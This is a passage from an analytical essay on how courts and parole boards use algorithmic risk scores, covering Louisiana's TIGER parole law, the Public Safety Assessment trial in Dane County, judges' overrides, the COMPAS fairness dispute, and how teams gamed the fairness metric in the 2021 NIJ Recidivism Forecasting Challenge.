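The law also assumes that nothing a moderate-risk prisoner does in prison could make that person suitable for parole, a stronger claim than LSU's accuracy figure supports. Researchers could test this by checking whether, among moderate-risk people the board released between 2018 and 2024, those with clean disciplinary records and completed programmes did much better than the rest. If they did, the score would be leaving out information that matters for parole. The test would be imperfect because the board chose whom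 to release.

Cizek's distinction between what a score means and whether its use is justified fits this case. A TIGER score may still mean what it meant in 2018. On Kane's account, though, the state needs a new validity argument because it now uses the score for a different decision. Under either view, "validated" in the law cannot refer to an accuracy figure alone.

Supporters of the law gave reasons that have little to do with prediction. Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the law, said the board received too many unrealistic applications and that the change would make it more efficient. Governor Jeff Landry called early release an insult to victims. ProPublica found that the number of cases before the board had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023, which weakens McMath's efficiency argument.

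The score's effects are hard to separate from those of other changes. In a later analysis, ProPublica counted 185 people paroled in Landry's first two years as governor, compared with 858 in the two years before, while hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. The state had also started to require unanimous votes and three years without a major disciplinary offence, and Landry had appointed five of the seven board members. The board's director said that many of the people who were easiest to parole had already been released under earlier reforms. The clearest sign of TIGER's effect is that the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between August and mid-December 2024. The policy was still in place in May 2026, when *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) described its growing costs.

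Selective labels also complicate the debate. According to state figures that ProPublica quotes against Landry's claims, 40.3 percent of people released at the end of their sentences returned within five years, compared with 22.2 percent of those released on parole. This gap shows that the board's choices, the parole system or both were working reasonably well, but it does not show that parole reduces reoffending, because boards try to parole the people least likely to reoffend. Future data will be even harder to interpret because people with moderate and high ratings will now leave prison later and mostly without parole supervision.

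### Which changes researchers can correct for

Statisticians have long known how to correct for some of these changes. One method, reweighting, works when the mix of people changes but each kind of person behaves as before. Suppose a court used to release equal numbers of people facing misdemeanours and felonies, with rearrest rates of 10 and 20 percent, for an average of 15 percent. After a reform, three quarters of released people face felonies. Giving the old felony cases more weight gives an estimate of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 20, or 17.5 percent, without waiting for new outcomes. But reweighting can't help with kinds of people the old court never released, because the data contain no such cases to reweight.

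If reminders or new services change how people behave, reweighting old records will give the wrong answer, and the court needs a new validation study. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*, a large-scale example, used 131,899 assessments from 2012 to 2022 to check an instrument developed in Canada. If people still rank in the same order of risk, adjusting the probability attached to each score may be enough. If the order has changed, as with the forgetful defendants, the instrument itself needs to change. Either way, the court must wait for outcomes, and fully checking a score that predicts arrests within two years takes at least two years.

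An agency can get an earlier warning by tracking each month how many people receive high scores, how many people judges release, and how many of those released miss court. A sudden change would suggest that the old validation no longer applies. This monitoring will not show whether a tool overestimates the risk of people in jail. To find out, a court would also need lenient judges who release similar people, or deliberate releases of some people near the cut-off.

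To account for feedback, researchers can follow people through several assessments instead of one, record how heavily police patrol each area, and use measures of crime that don't depend on patrols. Revalidating with arrest records alone could make matters worse, because it may confirm predictions that the patrols produced.

None of these methods can justify a new use such as Louisiana's. Even if researchers revalidated TIGER every year and found that it predicted reoffending well, the state would still have to explain why a moderate score should outweigh everything a prisoner has done since entering prison.

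All of the workable corrections also need new outcomes, the identity of the judge, or a record of what officials did with the score, and a fixed benchmark has none of these. Someone could publish an updated court benchmark every few years and rerun older algorithms on it. The updates would show whether rankings stay the same when policy changes, which no single version can show.

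## What judges and officials do with a score

The third premise in the case against these benchmarks is that a score's effect depends on officials' discretion. If they can follow a score, ignore it or mention it only when it suits them, an algorithm could perform best on a benchmark and change nothing in court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good test of this premise because dozens of jurisdictions use it with the same formula, and one county ran a randomised trial of it.

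### From nine facts to a ruling

Researchers funded by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, finished developing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013. It uses nine factors covering a person's age, current charge and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. Software assigns points for these factors and converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags people with a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, prohibits users from changing the nine factors, altering their points or merging the scores into one.

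Each jurisdiction draws up its own table, now called a Release Conditions Matrix, to turn a defendant's scores into a recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains how. Local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others agree on a release level for every pair of scores, and on the conditions for each level. If a defendant scores 3 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest, one county might choose a level that requires a monthly phone call, and another a level that requires meetings in person. The levels are "presumptive", meaning that judges should start from them but may depart from them when they know more about the case.

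The table also has to account for things the scores leave out. Someone with no criminal record who is charged with a first-degree violent offence would score very low, so many places advise judges to consider a stricter level for such charges.

Officials can't determine where to draw the lines in this table from accuracy figures alone. In the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, people with the lowest scores succeeded about 90 percent of the time, but a county that has just adopted it doesn't know its own rates. Once it knows them, it must still decide how much risk justifies restricting someone's freedom.

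Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe how officials used risk scores in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Each morning, staff looked up the criminal records of newly arrested people, ran the software and printed a report with the scores and the local table's recommendation. That afternoon, a judicial officer called a commissioner chose between a signature bond, which let the defendant leave without paying, and cash bail. The commissioner reread the charges and the police affidavit and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner usually ordered one. Each hearing lasted three to seven minutes.

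The score had a narrow role in this choice because state law let commissioners set cash bail only at the amount needed to make a defendant return to court. They therefore focused on the risk of a missed hearing, and a better prediction of new arrests would have had limited effect on the ruling.

The recommendation had more influence on supervision. Commissioners who referred someone to the county's pretrial office rarely specified how closely to supervise that person. When a case had a printout, the office used the level in the table.

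Judges could consult the printouts again when they reviewed a defendant's bail, but few did. Nicholas McNamara, one of those few, looked at the two scores and the records behind them. He paid little attention to the recommendation, or to the violence flag, because he did not know how the software calculated it.

### The same scores in different counties

The same score can lead to very different advice depending on the local table. In Davis County, Utah, under the Utah State Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix*, people at the two highest levels get extra court reminders or other help getting to court, and may have to report by video or in person. Dane County's table recommended cash bail for some people. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, adopted the PSA in 2015 and recommended detention for people with the highest scores, according to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help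 Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*.

Cook County's practice conflicts with the 2022 rules, under which a matrix should never include detention. A court may detain someone only after a hearing and only as state and federal law allow, so Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research wants judges to use the matrix only after they have decided to release someone. The rules also exclude financial conditions, so Dane County's table would break them too. A benchmark that ranked the PSA against other algorithms would produce the same result for all three counties.

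Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023. A judge can now jail someone before trial only if a prosecutor asks for it and proves it is necessary. *Bond Court Observations* notes that the law also forbids judges from denying release based solely on a risk assessment tool.

Cook County judges still receive PSA scores. *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 167 detention hearings that volunteers watched in Chicago in May and June 2025. About 51 of the defendants had low scores, which signal release with limited conditions. Judges ordered jail or electronic monitoring for 41 of them.

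Segal and colleagues, whose organisation had campaigned for the new law, concluded that judges did not appear to take the scores into account. In the hearings the volunteers observed, judges jailed or monitored roughly 86 percent of all defendants and 80 percent of those with low scores, so a low score seems to have made little difference. But prosecutors had asked for detention in all of these cases, about two-thirds of which were for gun possession. The sample left out people with low scores whom prosecutors did not try to jail.

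The judges may also have had lawful reasons, since Illinois law requires them to consider facts that the PSA leaves out, such as a defendant's access to weapons. In WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026), a spokesperson for the county's chief judge replied that judges and prosecutors were using the discretion the law gives them. Whichever side is right, these rulings would have been hard to predict from the PSA's accuracy.

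### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County used something like a coin flip before each first hearing to decide whether the commissioner and the lawyers would receive the PSA printout. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses part of the data to compare a judge alone, a judge with the recommendation, and the recommendation by itself.

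They considered two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, nobody can count the false positives, but researchers can use the trial to work out how much their number changed. Suppose the county held 1,000 hearings without the printout and 1,000 with it.

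| Ruling and result | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 140 | 150 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 560 | 570 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

The printout led to ten more false negatives. Chance decided which hearings had a printout, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would have no new arrest on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number. But ten more of those people received signature bonds when the commissioner had the printout, so ten fewer must have received cash bail. The total number of mistakes therefore stayed the same. In general,

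change in cost = change in false negatives − ℓ × change in correct signature bonds

where ℓ is again the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. In the example, ℓ is 1 and the change in cost is 10 − 10, or zero.

The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only by changing the ruling, and that a judge's seeing it in one case does not affect rulings in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible. Even so, a judge who had learned how the PSA ranks people might have used that knowledge in hearings without a printout, which would hide some of the printout's effect.

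The data covered 1,891 cases. The judge ruled against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of them, and when the two disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher. When the judge saw the recommendation, agreement rose by about 5.6 percentage points, but the rulings did not become more accurate. The overall error rate stayed the same, and neither kind of error changed by a statistically significant amount.

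Following the recommendation every time would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge's decisions did, without clearly reducing false negatives. The judge was clearly better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest after a signature bond (ℓ ≥ 1.78). At lower values of ℓ, the trial could not show which was better, and the recommendation did not do better than the judge at any value tested.

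They also gave the PSA's inputs for each case to Llama3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama3 was also harsher than the judge and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail in every group they examined. This is weak evidence about what a newer model with the full case file would do, because Llama3 is now old and had only those inputs, while the judge could also read the police affidavit and hear from both lawyers.

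The trial has other limits. Although the paper appeared in 2025, it uses interim data from about 40 percent of the cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. They also treat all cash bail alike, whether $100 or $10,000. They say "the same human judge" decided cases with and without the printout, but not how many judges took part. The trial's final report refers to "commissioners." If only one or two people made most of the decisions, we can learn a lot from the nearly 2,000 cases about how those people used the PSA, but little about how other judges would use it.

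### Why the outcomes did not change

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results from the full trial. Giving commissioners the printout had a modest effect on their rulings. Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 percent received signature bonds when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58 percent without it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

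These changes did not measurably improve outcomes. Twenty-eight percent of defendants had new criminal activity with the printout and 27 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

One of two tentative explanations from Danser and colleagues is that the PSA may not have predicted well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2020) is more favourable, citing validation studies from four other states. Both could be right, since the studies cover different places.

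The second explanation is that bail had little effect. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would behave better if they received cash bail instead of a signature bond. The rest would behave the same either way. If a score changes the ruling in 10 percent of cases and only 5 percent of the people affected respond to the change, it alters the behaviour of 5 defendants in every 1,000. More accurate software could help a commissioner find the people who respond to bail only if it predicted that response. The usual benchmark label records whether someone was arrested again, and an algorithm could predict that perfectly without identifying anyone whom bail would deter.

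The PSA may still have had a benefit that these outcomes don't measure. Greiner and colleagues found that, in the first year of cases, bail types and amounts varied much less when the commissioner had the printout. People who value consistent treatment could reasonably count that as an improvement, if the rulings are also fair.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research cites a more encouraging study. Judges usually followed their local matrix, and people in places with a matrix came to court more often and had fewer problems with the law. But places that adopt a matrix may also differ in other ways, such as sending more reminders, and those differences could explain the better results. Dane County's study used random assignment, which rules out that explanation, so its disappointing results are stronger evidence, at least about Dane County.

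### Kentucky and Virginia

A recommendation can influence judges independently of the prediction behind it. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when the recommendations that judges received changed but the predictions did not, and found that the new recommendations changed the judges' decisions. The software was as accurate as before, so a benchmark of its accuracy could not have detected this effect.

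Such effects may not last. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) describes economist Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky judges, who sharply increased their use of risk assessments, then cut back just as sharply as administrative support for the tool waned. A trial covering only the first few months would have been misleading about the long-term effect.

Stevenson and a fellow economist, Jennifer Doleac, later wrote *Roadblock to Reform*, a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia. They concluded that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them", according to the summary in the American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018). They also give a political reason why judges might resist advice to release people. Twenty-nine states elect their trial judges, and in two more the legislature appoints and reappoints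 them, so judges have a strong incentive not to look soft on crime.

Virginia has used risk scores to make sentences both lighter and heavier. It was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines so that the lowest-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternatives to the usual sentence. According to *Judging Risk*, 46 percent of the people who qualified for this assessment in 2016 scored low enough to be eligible for an alternative. Judges still decided whether to grant one.

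Another assessment, for sex offenders, could only raise the recommended range, and a high score increased the upper end of that range by up to 300 percent. Stevenson and Doleac found in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault then rose sharply, but sentences for rape fell. Knowing how well the assessment predicted reoffending, or even that it was designed to lengthen sentences, would not have led anyone to expect shorter sentences for rape.

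*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how judges in Pennsylvania ignored a risk assessment tool meant for sentencing, and the tool had no effect on their sentences. The paper uses this case to argue that such tools take a lot of resources and have not shown practical benefits.

### When overriding a score is a mistake

Judges who override a score may be correcting it or adding mistakes of their own. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines which of these happened in a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first places to adopt pretrial risk assessment. Judges there responded to the recommendations, since release rates fell sharply at the score where the advice changed from release to detain. But they also often overrode the recommendations, for people with both high and low scores.

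A strict judge will usually see less misconduct among released defendants than a lenient one, even if the two are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, and 18 percent of those released miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores would have reduced that figure to 16 percent, the judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2 percentage points. The researchers used the cases of more lenient judges to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released, much as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

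On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm were both more accurate and fairer.

The better judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether defendants could afford bail, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges overreacted by detaining more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable improvement in outcomes.

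The comparison may favour the algorithm because it treats preventing misconduct as a judge's only aim. A judge who accepts a slightly higher risk to keep a parent at home with young children would look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. These checks answer much of the objection, but the algorithm still predicts the same kind of recorded events that the researchers use to grade the judges. If police arrest people in one neighbourhood too readily, a judge who allows for this will seem to make mistakes.

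The results also seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the recommendation. This may be partly because Ben-Michael and colleagues did not hold the release rate constant, so they tested the PSA's scores together with the county's table. Suppose 250 of 1,000 defendants would have a new arrest if released. A judge requires cash bail from 250 people, including 100 who would have a new arrest, which makes 150 false positives and 150 false negatives. The tool's table requires it from 400 people, including 175 who would have a new arrest, which makes 225 false positives and 75 false negatives. Both make 300 errors, but the tool looks harsher.

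Now suppose the county changes the table so that only the 250 people with the highest scores must pay, and 120 of them would have a new arrest. The tool then makes 130 mistakes of each kind, or 260 in all, which is fewer than the judge makes, even though its scores have not changed. A tool can therefore rank people by risk better than a judge does and still produce worse recommendations if local officials set the thresholds too low.

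### Citing scores when they help

Interviews and observation can show why judges follow some scores and not others. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Many judges doubted the scores but found them useful when they were short of time. One described running into court unprepared, opening a defendant's file and going straight to the score.

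Judges also used the scores to defend decisions that might be unpopular. Judge Hall admitted to sometimes citing a score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted in jail. In the court Esthappan observed, judges often opened by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When a score did not support what they wanted to do, they would say they were deciding "despite" the score and give their own view of the case.

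Judges override both high and low scores. Judge Garcia recalled disregarding a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched Garcia order detention for someone with a low score who had allegedly used a gun with an extended magazine. Both decisions may have been sensible, since the scores leave out the type of weapon and may give too much weight to old convictions. But judges told Esthappan that they faced public criticism when someone they released later hurt somebody, and no similar pressure when they detained someone needlessly. This gives them a reason to override low scores more readily than high ones.

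The interviews cannot show how common these habits are. The 27 judges were 44 percent of those hearing such cases in the four courts, and those who agreed to talk may have differed from the rest. People are also not always aware of what influences them.

In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 percent of judges reported that they always or often made decisions in line with the recommendations. But a judge can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so in most cases the judge would have reached the same answer as the PSA without it.

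### Accurate software that lawyers did not use

*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave new software to public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. The software predicted the sentence a client would receive. Such a forecast could help a client decide whether to accept a plea deal, and past rulings are a suitable answer key for it. Judges might resist scores because they see them as a threat to their authority, but that would not explain the results with public defenders.

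The defenders had shown strong interest in the software beforehand, and in tests it predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentences.

Abrams and colleagues give several reasons. The lawyers were reluctant to change their routines and doubted that the software would help enough to justify the effort. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had, though it was still more accurate than their intuition. Difficult ethical choices in its design also reduced trust. A benchmark could have measured the software's accuracy, but not these reactions.

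In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), 14 public defence practitioners saw the most promise in tools that could transcribe, summarise and combine large amounts of digital evidence. They also described barriers of cost, office rules, confidentiality and poor quality. Of these, only poor quality has much to do with how well a tool performs on a test. The study still calls for benchmarks based on real defence work, which could help a lawyer choose between two transcription tools.

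### What accuracy predicts about decisions

This evidence supports the third premise, but not the stronger claim that discretion makes a score's effects impossible to predict. In Dane County, judges ruled closer to the recommendation when they had the printout. In Kentucky, new recommendations changed decisions, and in the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell where the advice changed. Officials respond to scores, though how much they respond varies widely and the effect can fade.

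Accuracy is most informative when officials apply a score with little or no discretion. If a pretrial office automatically supervises people according to their scores, or a state bars everyone above a threshold from parole, as Louisiana does, the score's errors lead directly to errors in how officials treat people. Even then, the effect also depends on the threshold and on whether the supervision or extra prison time does any good. When a judge decides, accuracy sets a rough limit on how much following the score could help. The actual effect depends on which scores the judge follows, and Angelova and colleagues found that even judges in the same court differed greatly in how well they chose which to follow.

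Researchers might try to build this response into a benchmark. Ben-Michael and colleagues have published their data, and their method can compare the Dane County judge with any new algorithm that wasn't part of the trial, as they did with Llama3. This would be a better test than the COMPAS data, because it includes the judge's decisions and accounts for the outcomes nobody saw. But it would test the algorithm only as a replacement for the judge. To learn whether the algorithm's advice would improve the judge's decisions, researchers would have to run another trial in which the judge sees that advice.

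## Fairness scores and the 2021 Recidivism Forecasting Challenge

Ranking algorithms by fairness requires a numerical measure of fairness. The fourth premise in the case against court benchmarks is that choosing this measure means choosing between contested values. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, whose scores were fair by one reasonable standard and unfair by another. In 2021 a US government agency built one of these standards into the scoring formula of a public contest, and at least three teams that rated nobody as likely to reoffend won fairness prizes.

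### Two verdicts on COMPAS

ProPublica tested COMPAS by treating a medium or high score as a prediction that police would arrest the person again within two years, then comparing these predictions with what happened.

| Score and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
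| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

These counts give false positive rates of 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, the basis of ProPublica's main finding. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, 48 percent of white defendants had low scores, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

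In *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016), Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan grouped defendants by score instead of by outcome, and argued that a score meant much the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among defendants with a medium or high score in ProPublica's table, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. If it had differed a lot between the groups, a judge would have had to know a defendant's race to interpret the score.

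*Reprogramming Fairness*, a law review note, points out that both claims were true. Correcting ProPublica's sampling mistake doesn't remove the disagreement.

### Why COMPAS could not meet both standards

In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that a gap like this forces the two standards apart. The result follows from the equation

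FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the group's base rate of new arrests and PPV is the positive predictive value. FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool marked as low risk.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people have a new arrest. A tool with an FNR of 0.35 flags 65 percent of them, or 325. If its PPV is 0.6, those 325 are 60 percent of everyone it flags, so it also flags about 217 of the 500 people with no new arrest. Its false positive rate is therefore 217 out of 500, or about 43 percent.

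If a second group has a base rate of 0.4 and the same PPV and FNR, the tool correctly flags 260 people and must wrongly flag about 173 of the 600 who had no new arrest, or 29 percent. The tool's flags are equally reliable for both groups, and it finds the same share of people who had a new arrest in each, but its false positive rates are 14 points apart.

A developer could equalise the false positive rates at 29 percent and keep both predictive values at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 57 percent of the people with a new arrest in the first group, compared with 35 percent in the second. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. Berk and colleagues (2018) expect similar trade-offs outside the courts, in mortgage lending, employment, college admissions and medical diagnosis.

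The equation doesn't explain why base rates differ. Part of the gap in court data may come from policing, but a tool fitted to recorded arrests will face the same conflict whatever the cause.

### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

The arithmetic creates a moral dilemma only if both standards measure something that matters. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman defends the relevance of error rates. She argues that predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about someone, while fairness mainly concerns how the judge should treat them. The balance between false positives and false negatives bears on treatment because it reflects how an institution weighs the harm of needlessly restricting people against the harm of wrongly releasing them.

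In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, but about 0.8 among white defendants. It looks as if needless detention counted as a less serious error when the defendant was Black. Hellman treats a difference like this as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof.

Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that even a perfectly fair prediction can produce unequal error rates. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its exact chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads each coin's number and predicts heads if the number is above one half. It ignores which room someone is in, and no better prediction is possible.

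Suppose room A has ten coins with an 80 percent chance of heads and ten with a 20 percent chance, while room B has ten at 60 percent and ten at 40 percent. On average, ten coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. Of the ten coins that land tails in each room, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for two in room A and four in room B. The false positive rate is twice as high in room B because its outcomes are harder to predict, but it is hard to say who has been treated unfairly.

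Robert Long reaches a similar conclusion in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021). He argues that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. If he is right, it is a mistake to speak of a trade-off between the two standards, because that assumes both matter.

A false positive rate can fall for bad reasons, which is one reason to take this view seriously. Suppose 400 people in a group would not reoffend, and a tool flags 180 of them, or 45 percent. Police then start arresting people in that group for trivial offences, which brings another 100 low-risk people before the court. The tool flags none of them and none reoffend. The false positive rate drops to 180 out of 500, or 36 percent, although nobody is better off and 100 more people have been arrested.

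*People Are Not Coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) identifies a weakness in Hedden's example. The algorithm uses each coin's own chances, but a court's tool predicts what a defendant will do from how other people with similar records behaved. Defendants may have a complaint about this generalisation that the coin holders don't have, especially if it is less accurate for their group.

Equal predictive value is also an unreliable standard of fairness. Suppose half the people in a neighbourhood have a 10 percent risk of a new arrest and the other half have a 50 percent risk. A tool that uses only the neighbourhood to predict risk would give everyone a score of 30 percent. The score would be right on average but would hide the low risk of half the residents. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that people do not usually think a hiring process is unfairly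 biased just because its assessments fail this sort of test, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

Based on the coin example alone, I think Hedden and Long are right that unfairness can't consist of unequal false positive rates.

Differences in false positive rates can still be a reason to investigate, which is all Hellman claims. Deducting marks for every such difference is justified only if the difference is itself unfair, and none of these philosophers defends that stronger claim.

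### A benchmark built by government

The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, launched its Recidivism Forecasting Challenge in April 2021. The contest offered $723,000 in prizes and used records of 25,835 people whom Georgia released from prison to parole between 2013 and 2015. Teams had to forecast each person's probability of arrest for a new felony or misdemeanour. *Challenge Accepted?* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest in detail.

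Entrants received the outcomes for about 70 percent of these people and made forecasts for the other 7,807, according to the institute's own analysis, *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022). The contest had three rounds, one for each year after release, and anyone with a new arrest in one year was removed from the data for the next. More than 70 teams took part. The contest was a benchmark in the full sense because it had a fixed dataset, shared metrics and a public ranking.

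The institute measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(fᵢ − Aᵢ)²

Here n is the number of people, fᵢ is the forecast probability for person i, and Aᵢ is 1 if that person had a new arrest and 0 if not. A forecast of 25 percent adds 0.0625 to the sum if the person had no new arrest and 0.5625 if they did. Lower scores are better, and giving everyone a 50 percent chance always scores 0.25.

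White and colleagues also tested forecasts that used only average arrest rates by age, race and sex. For men in the first year, the best of these had an error score of 0.210, compared with 0.190 for the winning entry. The winner's advanced methods and dozens of extra facts about each person reduced the error by about 10 percent.

Separate prizes rewarded forecasts that were both accurate and racially fair. The formula for these was

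fairness score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR for Black parolees − FPR for white parolees|)

and the highest score won. A forecast of 0.5 or more counted as a prediction of a new arrest. The institute considered using false negatives as well, but chose false positives because wrongly labelling people as high risk can lead to excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes for them. This is a sensible reason, and the institute deserves credit for stating it. It is also a value judgement about which mistakes matter.

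### Winning by flagging nobody

A team could avoid the formula's penalty by lowering every forecast of 0.5 or more to 0.4999. It would then predict no new arrests, so both false positive rates would be zero.

Lowering forecasts to just below 0.5 reduces accuracy very little. If a person's true chance of a new arrest is 55 percent, the expected squared error is 0.2475 for a forecast of 0.55 and 0.2500 for a forecast of 0.4999. Few forecasts were above 0.5 anyway, since only about 30 percent of parolees had a new arrest in the first year.

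Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, tested this on the 18,028 people whose outcomes the institute had published. They built their models with data on 9,000 people and tested them on the rest. Ordinary linear regression had a Brier score of 0.192 and false positive rates of 4.8 percent for Black parolees and 3.0 percent for white parolees, which gave a fairness score of 0.793. Capping its forecasts just below the cutoff raised the fairness score to 0.808. They then repeated the test with a lower cutoff.

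| Method | Score with cutoff at 0.5 | Score with cutoff at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.793 | 0.702 |
| Regression trained to narrow the racial gap | 0.794 | 0.725 |
| Regression with high forecasts for Black parolees lowered | 0.804 | 0.795 |
| Regression with all forecasts capped | 0.808 | 0.798 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, a method designed to make regression fairer barely improved its score. Capping the predictions scored best, even though it made the model useless for identifying anyone at high risk. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 revealed a much larger racial gap, with false positive rates of 48.5 and 35.4 percent for ordinary regression. But capping still scored at least as well as every other method tested, so the lower cutoff didn't close the loophole.

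Mohler and Porter also entered the contest, as Team PASDA. They capped their forecasts for women and came first, third and second in the three rounds of the women's fairness category. They never reached the top five in the men's category. *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA* (Porter and Mohler, 2022) shows that they capped the men's forecasts in the third round, when they missed fifth place by 0.0003, although they had earlier written that they did not cap them. Capping removed the penalty, but a team still needed accurate forecasts to beat others that had avoided it.

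Other winners used the same trick. In *Accounting for Racial Bias in Recidivism Forecasting, Year 3 Male Parolees Report*, Carroll, Carson and colleagues (2021) describe how their team from the software company SAS capped every forecast at 0.4999 and took first place for fairness among men in the third round. Their model was unbiased by the contest's measure, but they call this "a somewhat artificial perception". The runner-up, IdleSpeculation, did better in the accuracy contest, with a Brier score of 0.1463 against 0.149 for SAS. Without a penalty, those forecasts would have scored about 0.854 for fairness, above SAS's 0.851.

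Circo and Wheeler (2022), in *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, also kept every forecast below the cutoff and won several fairness prizes. In *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, they call their solution "trivial". They found that even without capping the forecasts, a cutoff of 0.5 missed nearly 84 percent of people arrested again in the second year.

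Their justification for capping confuses the false positive rate with predictive value, Northpointe's standard. They imagine a model that flags ten white women and ten Black women, of whom six and eight respectively have a new arrest, and describe this as a 20-point difference in false positive rates. But the false positive rate divides the mistakes by everyone without a new arrest, which in the second-round test data was about 386 white women and 225 Black women, so the rates would be roughly 1.0 and 0.9 percent. The penalty would still lower the score by about 0.001, and only 0.0004 separated second place from fourth in that category, so capping was the safer choice even with the arithmetic corrected.

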